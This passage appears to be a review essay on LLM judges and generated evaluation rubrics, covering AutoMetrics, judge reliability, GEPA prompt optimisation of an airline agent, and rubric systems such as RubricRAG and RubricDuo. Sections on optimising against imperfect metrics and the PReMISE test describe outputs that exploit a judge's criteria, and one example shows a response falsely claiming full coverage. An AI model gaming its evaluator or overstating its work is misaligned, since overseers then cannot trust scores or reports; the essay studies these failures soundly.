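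That instruction is sensible, but it can inflate stability, because a metric without randomness should give an unchanged text the same score. If half the "altered" texts were identical to the originals, a metric whose scores moved by 0.20 on the other half would have a stability of 0.90 instead of 0.80. Ryan and colleagues don't report how often the model returned the original.

### How the metrics did

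Ryan and colleagues measured sensitivity and stability on simplified sentences, chatbot replies and travel plans, with 30 trials. Sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8% across the datasets, compared with 50% for random scores. Stability was also higher than the random baseline on all three, by more than the 95% confidence intervals.

Random scores are an easy baseline to beat. The hand-written judge and DnA-Eval also did well on this test, and the best stored metric was quite stable. The results therefore show that LLM judges usually detect deliberate damage, but give little evidence on whether generated criteria help. Ranking two ordinary travel plans is probably harder than telling a plan from a damaged copy.

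The test may also be circular, because a language model made the alterations and language models did most of the judging. They may apply similar criteria for what makes a text worse. If one model removes links from a travel plan and another lowers the score for missing links, sensitivity will be high even if travellers don't care about links.

To check the alterations, Ryan and colleagues had a colleague outside the project rate 150 simplified sentences using the original human instructions. The set contained 30 originals, 30 equal-quality versions and 90 worse versions. The ratings gave a sensitivity of 0.8275 and a stability of 0.8000, which they take as a sign that the alterations worked as intended.

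That seems fair for the worse versions, since a person could tell that most of them were worse. (No count out of 90 gives 0.8275, but 72 out of 87 is 0.8276, so one original and its three worse versions may be missing.) The stability figure is less reassuring. If it was calculated with the formula, and the 100-point scale was converted to run from 0 to 1, the colleague's ratings of supposedly equal sentences differed by 20 points on average. Either many of the "equal" versions weren't equal or the ratings were noisy, and with only one rater, we can't tell which. The check also covers only one of the three tasks.

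### Why harmless edits need human checks

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version of the same experiment. They edited scientific claims and asked LLM judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, kept the claim's meaning. Others, such as deleting "may", made the claim stronger or broader. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third judged them, but three people decided whether each edit had changed the claim's meaning.

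Only 96 of the 190 edits intended as harmless survived the human check and the agreement rules. A common problem was that the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In the first batch of padded sentences, a majority of the annotators thought the claim's strength had changed in 67.4% of cases. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't fix this, but a program that rejected sentences with certain phrases brought the figure down to 10.9%. AutoMetrics relies on a prompt alone, so some of its equal-quality versions have probably changed in quality too.

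On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that mattered. All seven are fairly small or cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. The figures also aren't comparable with those for AutoMetrics, where the damage could be obvious and any drop in score counted. But in both cases, a developer can't tell from steady scores on harmless edits whether a judge will detect the edits that matter.

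### Consistent scores that are wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it twice on the same output. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of responses, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with average human ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. The nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noisy ratings weren't the cause. Both judges are old and small, and they scored the output of an even older model, so we can infer little about current judges from these correlations. Even with a better model, though, repeatability would be just as poor a substitute for accuracy.

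More elaborate reliability statistics have a similar problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. One standard measure of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so 0.52 is not evidence that the judge was poor. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

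Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. It showed that the judge was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejecting only 0.1% of those present. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself needs either correct labels or an experiment that varies the judge's instructions.

Agreement between judges isn't enough either, because they can all measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the false statements that cooperating AI agents asserted. Its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels the same way. A generated criterion can fail in the same way if its one-sentence description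 doesn't quite match what the raters cared about.

### Choosing outputs for people to label

All of this makes fresh human labels the best check on a finished metric, and a team can get more from each label by choosing the outputs carefully. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Have the judge and several other language models score every output.
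2. Calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models across the whole set.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
4. Pick the subset where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole set, and have people label only that one.

Suppose the judge's average tau with the other models is 0.50 on 500 travel plans. If three random subsets of 40 plans give 0.41, 0.49 and 0.58, people should label the second because its tau is closest to 0.50. If the judge's agreement with the other models is unusual on a subset, its agreement with people is likely to be unusual there too, so avoiding such subsets makes the estimate of human agreement more accurate.

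Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random subsets, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. It works for Kendall's tau, so an AutoMetrics user could apply it directly to outputs not used to build the metric. It would presumably help less if people's ratings depend on something that none of the models capture.

A metric can score well overall and still perform poorly on difficult outputs. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers tasks such as summarising code, recommends that people continue to review the items on which human raters disagree. A team needs at least two ratings per output to find those items, but most of the data AutoMetrics is designed for has only one.

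### Improving an airline agent

A developer may also want to use a metric to improve the system it scores. Ryan and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, the test with simulated airline customers, using 25 of its 50 airline tasks for training and 25 for testing.

The agent attempted each training task eight times, with slightly different amounts of randomness. The label for each attempt was the benchmark's own reward, which records whether the agent succeeded. AutoMetrics wrote 30 metrics from these attempts and selected five, of which three remained after the sign filter:

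| Metric | What it checks | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Membership benefits (rubric) | Correct baggage allowances, insurance and compensation for each membership tier | 41% |
| Escalation (rubric) | Transfers to a human when a request goes beyond the agent's powers | 30% |
| Policy compliance | Obeys the airline's rules, such as those on cancelling the cheapest tickets | 29% |

Ryan and colleagues then used these metrics as the target for GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites an agent's prompts and leaves the underlying model unchanged. GEPA repeats a cycle:

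1. Run the agent on a few training tasks and record its actions, its scores and any written feedback.
2. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it does better, score it on a larger set of tasks and add it to a pool.
4. Pick the next prompt to revise from those in the pool that do best on at least one task.

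The last step preserves variety. A prompt that handles one awkward refund better than all the other prompts stays available for revision, even if its average score is mediocre.

For comparison, Ryan and colleagues also ran GEPA with the benchmark's true reward as the target. These are the results on the 25 test tasks after 2,000 attempts, averaged over five trials:

| Agent | Accuracy | Equivalent number of tasks |
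|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.60 | 15 |
| GEPA with the true reward | 0.680 ± 0.11 | 17 |
| GEPA with generated metrics | 0.720 ± 0.06 | 18 |

### What the airline result supports

The agent improved when GEPA used the generated metrics, and Ryan and colleagues report that the gain over its starting accuracy is statistically significant. This is encouraging because the metrics were far from accurate, with a combined tau of 0.247 with the true reward. If that is tau-b and about 60% of the attempts succeeded, the combined metric would rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 68% of the time.

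The claim that generated metrics can "match or exceed" the true reward is much weaker. They differ by 0.04, or one test task. Matching the true reward also shows little, because its interval runs from 0.57 to 0.79 and includes the agent's starting accuracy.

As with the correlation results, the intervals capture only variation between repeated trials on the same test tasks, and a gain of 0.12 is three of those tasks. Even if the optimised agent solved three more tasks and lost none, a sign test would give p = 0.25. Ryan and colleagues also seem to have run the optimisation only once with each target and then tested the result five times. If so, the intervals also leave out variation between GEPA runs.

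Ryan and colleagues didn't use human labels, either. They used the true reward in place of the ratings a developer would collect. The true reward applies the same standard to every attempt, so the labels had none of the inconsistency and disagreement found in human ratings. A task with a true reward also doesn't need a generated metric. Generated metrics are needed for tasks like travel planning, but nobody has yet optimised a system for such a task with AutoMetrics and then asked people whether it got better.

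The experiment also lacks a comparison with a judge that simply checks whether the agent followed the airline's policy. All three metrics amount to that check, so a developer could have written such a judge without generating metrics. Running GEPA with it would show whether the generated criteria added anything. Part of the benefit might come simply from written feedback, because a judge's feedback can include the specific mistake, such as giving a gold member too few free bags, while a pass-or-fail reward only records a failure.

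### Overall agreement and choices within a task

To improve an agent, an optimiser needs a metric that gives the better of two attempts at the same task a higher score. Overall tau also rises when a metric separates easy tasks from hard ones, which is easier to do. Suppose all eight attempts at a simple booking succeed and all eight at a complicated refund fail. A metric that gives every booking 0.9 and every refund 0.3 ranks these 16 attempts perfectly, but it doesn't help the optimiser choose between two prompts.

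Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each. The judge, GPT-5, had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg then used the judge to pick the best of the four responses and calculated

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random pick).

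Suppose four responses have true quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a judge that picks the second-best response has a recovery of about −27%, slightly worse than chance. GPT-5's recovery over all the prompts was 21.0%.

Ties caused much of the problem, because GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. AutoMetrics averages the scores of several judges, which should break many ties, but each judge still scores one output at a time.

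*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar drop for judges of AI research agents. The judges were less accurate when picking the one sound piece of work from among several flawed ones than when comparing it with a single flawed one. Some drop is inevitable with more options, but an optimiser that tries hundreds of prompts also has to choose among many.

Ryan and colleagues report only the overall tau for the airline metrics. Calculating a separate tau for each task, across its eight attempts, would show much more clearly whether the metrics can guide an optimiser, at least on tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

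### Optimising against an imperfect metric

Optimising for a metric also favours prompts whose scores are too high for their quality. Suppose an optimiser tries 100 prompts, and the metric's scores and the true quality follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.38, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.25. The best of the 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the true quality of that prompt is, on average, only 0.38 × 2.5 = 0.95 standard deviations above. The prompt is still an improvement, but a developer who looked only at the score would expect a much larger one.

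This calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same during the search, which is optimistic. The metric matched the labels on the old system's outputs, but an optimiser can lead the system to produce very different ones. For example, an optimiser could meet much of the standard for a top score on the cultural rubric for travel plans by making every plan list five activities and three links, even if the traveller has no time for the activities or the links don't work.

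The airline metrics have a similar weakness. The escalation rubric gives the lowest score to an agent that never transfers difficult cases to a human, but a middling 3 to one that sometimes transfers customers without good reason. An agent that transferred every slightly awkward request would help few customers without breaking many rules. The rise in test accuracy, measured with the true reward rather than the generated metrics, suggests that this didn't happen much in 2,000 attempts.

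*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that searches for bad outputs that score well. One language model writes a response that should score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores the response, and another model, without seeing the score, decides whether it is a genuine answer or an exploit. Sensitivity and stability tests don't measure this risk, because they start from ordinary outputs and never search for exploits.

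On average, 46.4% of these attacks succeeded. Roy and colleagues then had a model repair the criteria, for example by listing what a judge must not reward or by capping the score when a response lacks something essential. They kept a repair only if it made the criterion harder to fool without making the judges much less consistent. The success rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 to 0.519), so it would have been a poor guide to how easy the criteria were to fool. AutoMetrics has no such test, though a developer could run one on the five selected metrics before starting an optimiser.

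Ryan and colleagues draw two lessons. The first is to collect diverse data rather than many examples from a few sources. Labels for 100 different customer requests would probably help AutoMetrics more than labels for eight attempts at each of 25 requests.

They also want developers to monitor the scores and the judges' feedback while an optimiser runs, even after experts have reviewed the metrics. But the scores will usually rise during optimisation whether or not the system is improving, so someone needs to rate a sample of the new outputs from time to time. If the metric's score keeps rising and those ratings don't, developers should stop optimising and build a new metric, using the new outputs and their ratings as examples.

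## Writing criteria from similar past rubrics

AutoMetrics needs human ratings of outputs on the new task before it can start. Other systems work without those ratings by having a language model write a rubric for each new query, using some rubrics from earlier queries as a guide. Most of the rubrics are lists of yes-or-no checks, which can be worth different numbers of points.

A travel company with 72 rated plans and no rubrics could use AutoMetrics but not these systems. A health service with a thousand past rubrics and a new question that nobody has answered yet could use these systems but not AutoMetrics, which needs rated answers. The language model chooses both the new criteria and their points. Without ratings, these systems can't use regression to test whether the criteria predict what people like, so bad criteria stay in.

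### RubricRAG step by step

The simplest of these systems comes from Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*. It works in four steps:

1. Store past queries with their rubrics. For health questions, these come from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection in which physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation.
2. Use single-vector search to find the stored queries closest in meaning to the new one.
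3. Put the closest queries and their rubrics into the prompt as examples, 20 for health questions and 5 for research tasks.
4. Have a language model, Qwen3-14B, write a rubric for the new query in the same format.

Each criterion has a whole number of points, positive for something a response should do and negative for something it should avoid. A judge checks the criteria one at a time, and the score is

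score = points of all satisfied criteria / total of the positive points

In one example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria, including 10 points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer and a 10-point deduction for suggesting unverified treatments such as steam from boiled herbs. Without examples, the model wrote ten short, sensible but general criteria. With retrieved rubrics, it wrote twelve, which covered preparing for transport and the lack of equipment in much more detail.

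The longer rubric repeats itself, though. Two criteria each award 10 points for advising a rapid transfer, and a third deducts 10 for failing to stress it. A response that omits the transfer therefore scores 30 points lower, and the positive points total only 57. The physicians' rubric has three very similar criteria, so the model may have picked up some of this repetition from its human examples.

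More seriously, five of the ten criteria in the rubric written without examples subtract points for good behaviour, such as −4 for a response that "does not downplay" the urgency of complications. These five add up to −17 and the other five add up to 17, so a response that satisfied all ten would score zero. Only one criterion in the rubric written with retrieved examples has this fault.

The mistake was probably common. When the judge scored physicians' own responses, the average was −0.035 with rubrics written without examples and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. Random examples from the bank raised the first average to 0.397. So the examples help partly by showing the scoring format, and they don't have to come from similar queries to do that.

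### What retrieval adds

Dhole and Agichtein tested RubricRAG on 300 HealthBench queries, a harder set of HealthBench queries, and the 101 research tasks in ResearchRubrics. They first measured how closely the generated rubrics resembled the human ones. They matched each generated criterion to the most similar human criterion and averaged the similarities. They then did the same starting from the human criteria and combined the two averages. They measured similarity both by shared words and by a small language model's rating of shared meaning.

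They also had a judge score one physician-written response per query, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. These are the results on the 300 HealthBench queries:

| Method | Shared words (ROUGE-L) | Shared meaning | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
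| Random examples | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Fine-tuning on past rubrics | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| RubricRAG, with reasoning | 0.245 | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| RubricRAG, without reasoning | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

RubricRAG without reasoning is best on all three measures, but its lead over random examples may come from retrieving similar queries, turning reasoning off, or both. By default, the model reasons at length before it writes a rubric, and the random-examples method seems to have used that default. With reasoning on, choosing similar queries instead of random ones raises the correlation only from 0.466 to 0.495. Turning reasoning off adds another 0.050. Dhole and Agichtein don't report random examples without reasoning, so the effect of retrieval could be much smaller than the full gap of 0.079 between the two methods.

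Closer resemblance to human rubrics did not always lead to better judging. Fine-tuning produced rubrics that shared more words with human ones than random examples did, but its correlation was slightly lower. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model partly for resemblance, did about as well as random examples on shared meaning but much worse on correlation. One likely reason is that these similarity measures compare the text of the criteria and ignore the points, so a criterion with the wrong sign can still count as a good match.

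With retrieval, the model missed 41% of the human criteria, down from 56% with no examples. The share of generated criteria with no human counterpart fell from 56% to 42%, but the share of overlapping pairs within a rubric rose from 13% to 17%. Dhole and Agichtein suggest merging the duplicates afterwards. The first two figures probably depend on shared words, because average word overlap is close to the 0.2 cut-off and average similarity in meaning is far above it. If so, some of the "missed" criteria may be present in different words.

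The correlations also use only one response per query, so they show whether two rubrics agree on which queries received good answers. A developer usually wants to know which of two answers to the same query is better. Dhole and Agichtein tested this separately by pairing each physician's response with a bad one, which a model wrote to satisfy rubrics for unrelated queries. RubricRAG's rubrics ranked the physician's response first more often than rubrics written with random examples or no examples did.

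### Distilling the past into a general set

A retrieved rubric can carry over details that don't fit the new task, such as a mention of snow monkeys in a rubric for a trip to Yangzhou. Some systems therefore turn past material into a pool of general criteria. Auto-Rubric and SibylSense build their pools from preferred and rejected responses, so they need examples of good and bad work but no finished rubrics.

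Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe Auto-Rubric, which produces one compact set for all queries:

1. A language model reads a query with a preferred and a rejected response, and writes criteria that explain the preference.
2. A judge applies those criteria to the two responses. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
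3. After every ten pairs, the software selects a varied subset of all the criteria so far.
4. When new pairs add almost nothing, the process stops, and the system groups the criteria under five headings.

For the third step, the software turns each criterion into a vector and measures the variety of a set by its coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

The columns of E are the vectors, n is the number of criteria, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. With natural logarithms and vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80, a close paraphrase (similarity 0.9) raises it to 0.88, and an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The coding rate clearly improves on the regression in AutoMetrics, which gives a copy as much weight as the original. But it ignores importance, so a trivial criterion can count for as much as an essential one.

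Auto-Rubric stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues compared it with the judge prompts from Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, two well-known chatbot benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on four sets of response pairs, using criteria from human preferences:

| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard prompt | MT-Bench prompt | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
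| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 88.9 |

Auto-Rubric beats the better hand-written prompt by 1 to 3 points. The gain is modest, but experts worked on those prompts, so they are a harder baseline than the one-line questions in the AutoMetrics experiments. The best trained reward model in the comparison did better than Auto-Rubric, at 90.9%.

Selecting criteria for variety helped. With Qwen3-32B, picking them at random instead lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on another. Checking the criteria against the known preference helped less consistently. Compared with revising them blindly, it added 2.3 points on one benchmark and only 0.3 on the other.

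### Pools sorted by category

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, keep a bank of criteria sorted into categories and have a model write a new rubric for each query. They started with eight queries, each with an expert's answer, and treated four answers from a small language model as the rejected ones. A larger model proposes criteria, and a judge scores how well each answer meets them. The reward for a criterion is

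reward = expert answer's score − average score of the model's answers,

with a deduction if the judge's scores are unstable. If the expert's answer scores 0.9 on a criterion and the four others average 0.5, the reward is 0.4. A language model files the criterion under a category, or creates a new one. For the next rubric, the prompt includes the best criteria from every category, so a few strong categories can't crowd out the rest. SibylSense doesn't search for similar queries.

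After the first eight rounds, the model proposes criteria without reading the expert's answer, because it won't have one for a new query. Its criteria then became more general. In summaries of government reports, for example, a criterion that penalized too much detail on funding figures had a reward of 0.167, while a later one that penalized numbers and examples not stated in the report had a reward of 0.500.

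A clear weakness of the reward is that it favours anything that distinguishes the expert's answers, including their style. In the medical bank, criteria against Markdown formatting and for short, plain paragraphs earned rewards of up to 1.000, the maximum, even though they don't assess whether the treatment is right.

Xu and colleagues partly fix this by training a model to satisfy the current rubrics and using its outputs as the new rejected answers. Once the model has learned the right style, its answers can no longer be told apart from the expert's by style. The medical bank then gained a criterion that an answer should explain why the recommended treatment suits the patient better than the alternatives.

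To test the rubrics, they trained Qwen3-8B with them as the reward and had another judge compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. On medical questions, the trained model won 60.6% of comparisons, against 51.2% when trained with rubrics written from a few examples and 49.6% when trained with the dataset's own rubrics. On government reports, it won 52.9%, a small improvement.

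CaRG, which Mao and colleagues developed for AI search of local services, stores evaluation dimensions, which are broader than criteria. According to *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026), it derives these dimensions from past queries and selects the relevant ones to guide each new rubric. For a restaurant search, a dimension might be price or distance, which the model would then turn into specific checks.

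### A large supply of machine-written rubrics

All these methods depend on past material, but human-written rubrics are scarce. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 queries on science, medicine, writing, chat and following instructions. Several models each write criteria from the query and a sample response, and a model merges their lists. It then uses two very good responses to add harder criteria that could separate an excellent response from an exceptional one. For code, a basic criterion might be whether the program is correct, and a harder one whether it also handles unusual inputs efficiently.

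The resulting rubrics average more than 30 criteria per query in writing and medicine. Li and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-14B, which then scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. They also rewrote the rubrics for an existing set of medical questions, and training on the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

It is less certain that they would make a good bank for retrieval. Dhole and Agichtein used human-written rubrics, and a model that learns from machine-written examples may copy their faults. Even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, satisfied only about 60% of RubricHub's weighted criteria. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the criteria are demanding, but some may be unnecessary.

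### The gap to human-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse machine-written rubrics are than human-written ones. Its benchmark has 1,147 queries, each with two responses, the human preference between them, and a human-written rubric. Two people drafted each rubric independently from the query alone, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

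The pairs are deliberately difficult. Many queries have unstated requirements, and the worse response is often longer, better formatted or more confident. Zhang and colleagues also looked for pairs on which judge models reasoned badly. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each judge picked the response that people preferred:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric |
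|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

The judge and the procedure stayed the same, so the gain of about 27 points came from the content of the rubrics. The gap was largest for safety questions, where judges with machine-written rubrics were right about 25% to 39% of the time, compared with about 90% for judges with human-written ones.

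In one example, a user asked for Java code to translate every possible SQL query into the format used by the MongoDB database. The human-written rubric required the response to state that covering all cases is unrealistic. The machine-written rubric instead required particular software libraries. Using the machine-written rubric, the judge accepted a response that falsely claimed to handle every case and rejected one that acknowledged its limits.

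Extra computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Repeated revision made almost no difference either. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight. The models seem to keep missing the same requirements, so more attempts mostly repeat the criteria they already had.

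Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated and human criteria one by one. Auto-Rubric, for example, covered 40% of the human criteria, and 76% of the criteria it generated matched no human criterion. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh. In *DoGBench* (2026), a study of software documentation, 137 generated criteria were absent from the maintainers' rubrics, but 76 of those were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. Experts who read the generated rubrics often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of.

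Human-written rubrics also vary in quality. *Rubricon* (2026), a later rubric generator, reviewed expert-written rubrics before choosing its test data and left out many datasets.

A better generation method can nearly close the accuracy gap between model-written and human-written rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 59.0% accuracy on RubricBench when a model writes its own rubrics in the ordinary way, about 82.8% with a new method, and 83.1% with human rubrics, all with the same judge. Human rubrics were still better on safety.

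### How much of the gap past rubrics close

Deng and colleagues tested RubricRAG and CaRG on both benchmarks, as baselines for their own system, RubricDuo. For RubricBench, they used 917 queries as the bank and 230 for testing. For HealthBench, they used Dhole and Agichtein's pairs of good and bad responses, and counted a tie as a failure. "Match" in the table combines the share of human criteria covered with the share of generated criteria that have a human counterpart. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

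| Source of the rubric | RubricBench match | RubricBench accuracy | HealthBench match | HealthBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 39.1 | 47.1 | 18.8 | 40.0 |
| Random past rubrics | 37.1 | 47.1 | 23.5 | 45.5 |
| RubricRAG | 38.1 | 50.7 | 25.5 | 47.6 |
| CaRG | 35.5 | 50.9 | 18.8 | 41.3 |
| Human | – | 75.1 | – | 56.1 |

RubricRAG and CaRG both lead to better judgements on RubricBench than rubrics written from the query alone, each closing about an eighth of the gap to human rubrics. Yet their rubrics match the human ones slightly less well than the query-only rubrics do. This is further evidence that measuring a rubric's similarity to human ones is a poor substitute for testing it on actual responses.

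On HealthBench, RubricRAG closes nearly half of the gap, but randomly chosen past rubrics give most of that gain. Health questions have a lot in common, so even a physician's rubric for an unrelated question is a useful example. The physicians' own rubrics reach only 56.1%, which suggests that these pairs are a rather noisy test.

The advantage may also shrink as models improve. When Deng and colleagues used a stronger model to write the rubrics for RubricBench, accuracy was 54.9% with the query alone, 55.5% with RubricRAG and 55.7% with CaRG. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

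### Human rubrics and one-line prompts

The RubricBench gap is consistent with the earlier result that AutoMetrics usually beats a hand-written judge, because people put far more work into the RubricBench rubrics. The hand-written judge for travel plans used the same bare satisfaction scale for every plan, whereas three people contributed to a separate rubric for each RubricBench query. A machine-written rubric can easily be better than the first and worse than the second. On RubricBench, all seven judges did 2 to 19 points better with the models' own rubrics than with no rubric, and better still with the human rubrics.

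The size of the gap doesn't apply to AutoMetrics either. Without ties, 27 percentage points of accuracy would equal a difference of 0.54 in Kendall's tau, more than the highest tau AutoMetrics achieved in its main results. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary outputs. Their models also wrote criteria from the query alone, whereas AutoMetrics learns from rated outputs and might discover some of the unstated requirements from them.

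Testing this would require a human-written rubric for each travel request, which the AutoMetrics experiments didn't include. Writing rubrics for 72 requests would be manageable, but a live product receives new requests all day, and people can't write a rubric for each one before the software scores the reply.

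## Matching past criteria by the requirement they check

A rubric for a similar past query can mislead, while a rubric for a different kind of query may contain the criterion that would help. Deng and colleagues built RubricDuo to address this problem, which they illustrate with a request for a hotel room for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The most similar past query asks for a family hotel at up to $300 a night. Its rubric limits the nightly rate but has no criterion on fees. If a language model copies that limit, a hotel at $290 a night passes, although two nights cost $580 before tax.

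The missing check is in a restaurant-booking rubric, which requires the total to include a service charge for large parties. A third rubric, for car rental, checks which charges are taxable. A search for queries about hotels would probably find neither rubric. RubricDuo therefore files each past criterion under the requirement it checks, such as staying within a budget, so a criterion from a restaurant booking can help with a hotel query.

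### Building the bank

The bank starts as a collection of past queries with human-written rubrics, which a language model processes in four steps:

1. It reads each query and notes what the user wants.
2. It labels each criterion with one or more of six dimensions: domain (facts about the subject), task (what the response has to do), response protocol (format and organisation), constraint (limits and conditions), general quality (such as clarity) and safety and policy.
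3. For each label, it names the specific requirement in the criterion, which Deng and colleagues call a local concept.
4. It groups the local concepts from all the rubrics by dimension and gives a common name, or shared concept, to requirements that recur.

The restaurant criterion caps the dinner at $180, including an 18% service charge that applies because the party has at least six people. It sets a spending limit, but it also depends on a rule about restaurants, so it gets two labels:

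| Level | Spending limit | Service charge |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Constraint | Domain |
| Local concept | Dinner spending limit | Restaurant service-fee rule |
| Shared concept | Budget compliance | Perhaps "mandatory charges" |

Deng and colleagues use "budget compliance" as the shared concept for a $100 dinner and a $200 trip, and it clearly covers the $180 dinner too. They don't name a shared concept for the service charge, so the one given in the table is a guess.

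The software stores all this as a graph that links each query to its criteria, each criterion to its local concepts, each local concept to a shared one, and each shared concept to a dimension. Starting from "budget compliance", the software can follow the links back to the restaurant criterion and the booking it came from. The model needs the booking as well as the criterion to make sense of the threshold of six people.

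Other systems also turn past rubrics into general principles, but keep only the principles for later use. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reduces physicians' criteria from HealthBench to 29 general ones, and a model picks the relevant ones for each new question. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 119 principles, written with physicians and sorted by factors such as urgency and the user's expertise. For each new question, a model turns about 23 of them into specific criteria. These systems would keep a principle such as "state the full cost", but would probably lose the detail that some charges depend on the size of the group.

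The graph's usefulness depends on how broad the shared concepts are. A concept as broad as "money" would put every criterion about prices into a single group, while one as narrow as "restaurant service charges" would never help with a hotel task. RubricDuo lets the language model decide how broad to make the concepts, and Deng and colleagues report no human check of the result. For Health-SCORE, two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups and found 95% correct.

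### Drafting the rubric

For a new query, the model identifies what the user wants and selects the shared concepts that seem relevant. RubricDuo also looks for similar past queries with both single-vector search and BM25, then merges the two rankings. It can't just add the scores, because a BM25 score might be 14 and a vector similarity 0.8, so BM25 would determine the merged ranking almost entirely.

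It uses reciprocal rank fusion instead, which ignores the scores and adds up a value for each position:

score(d) = Σᵣ 1 / (k + r(d))

Here r(d) is the position of item d in ranking r, and k is a constant. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, set k to 60. Suppose the two searches rank four past queries for the hotel request like this:

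| Past query | Single-vector rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family hotel, $300 a night | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| Group dinner, $180 in total | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |
| Flat for a weekend | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Day trip to a museum | 4 | 4 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 0.0313 |

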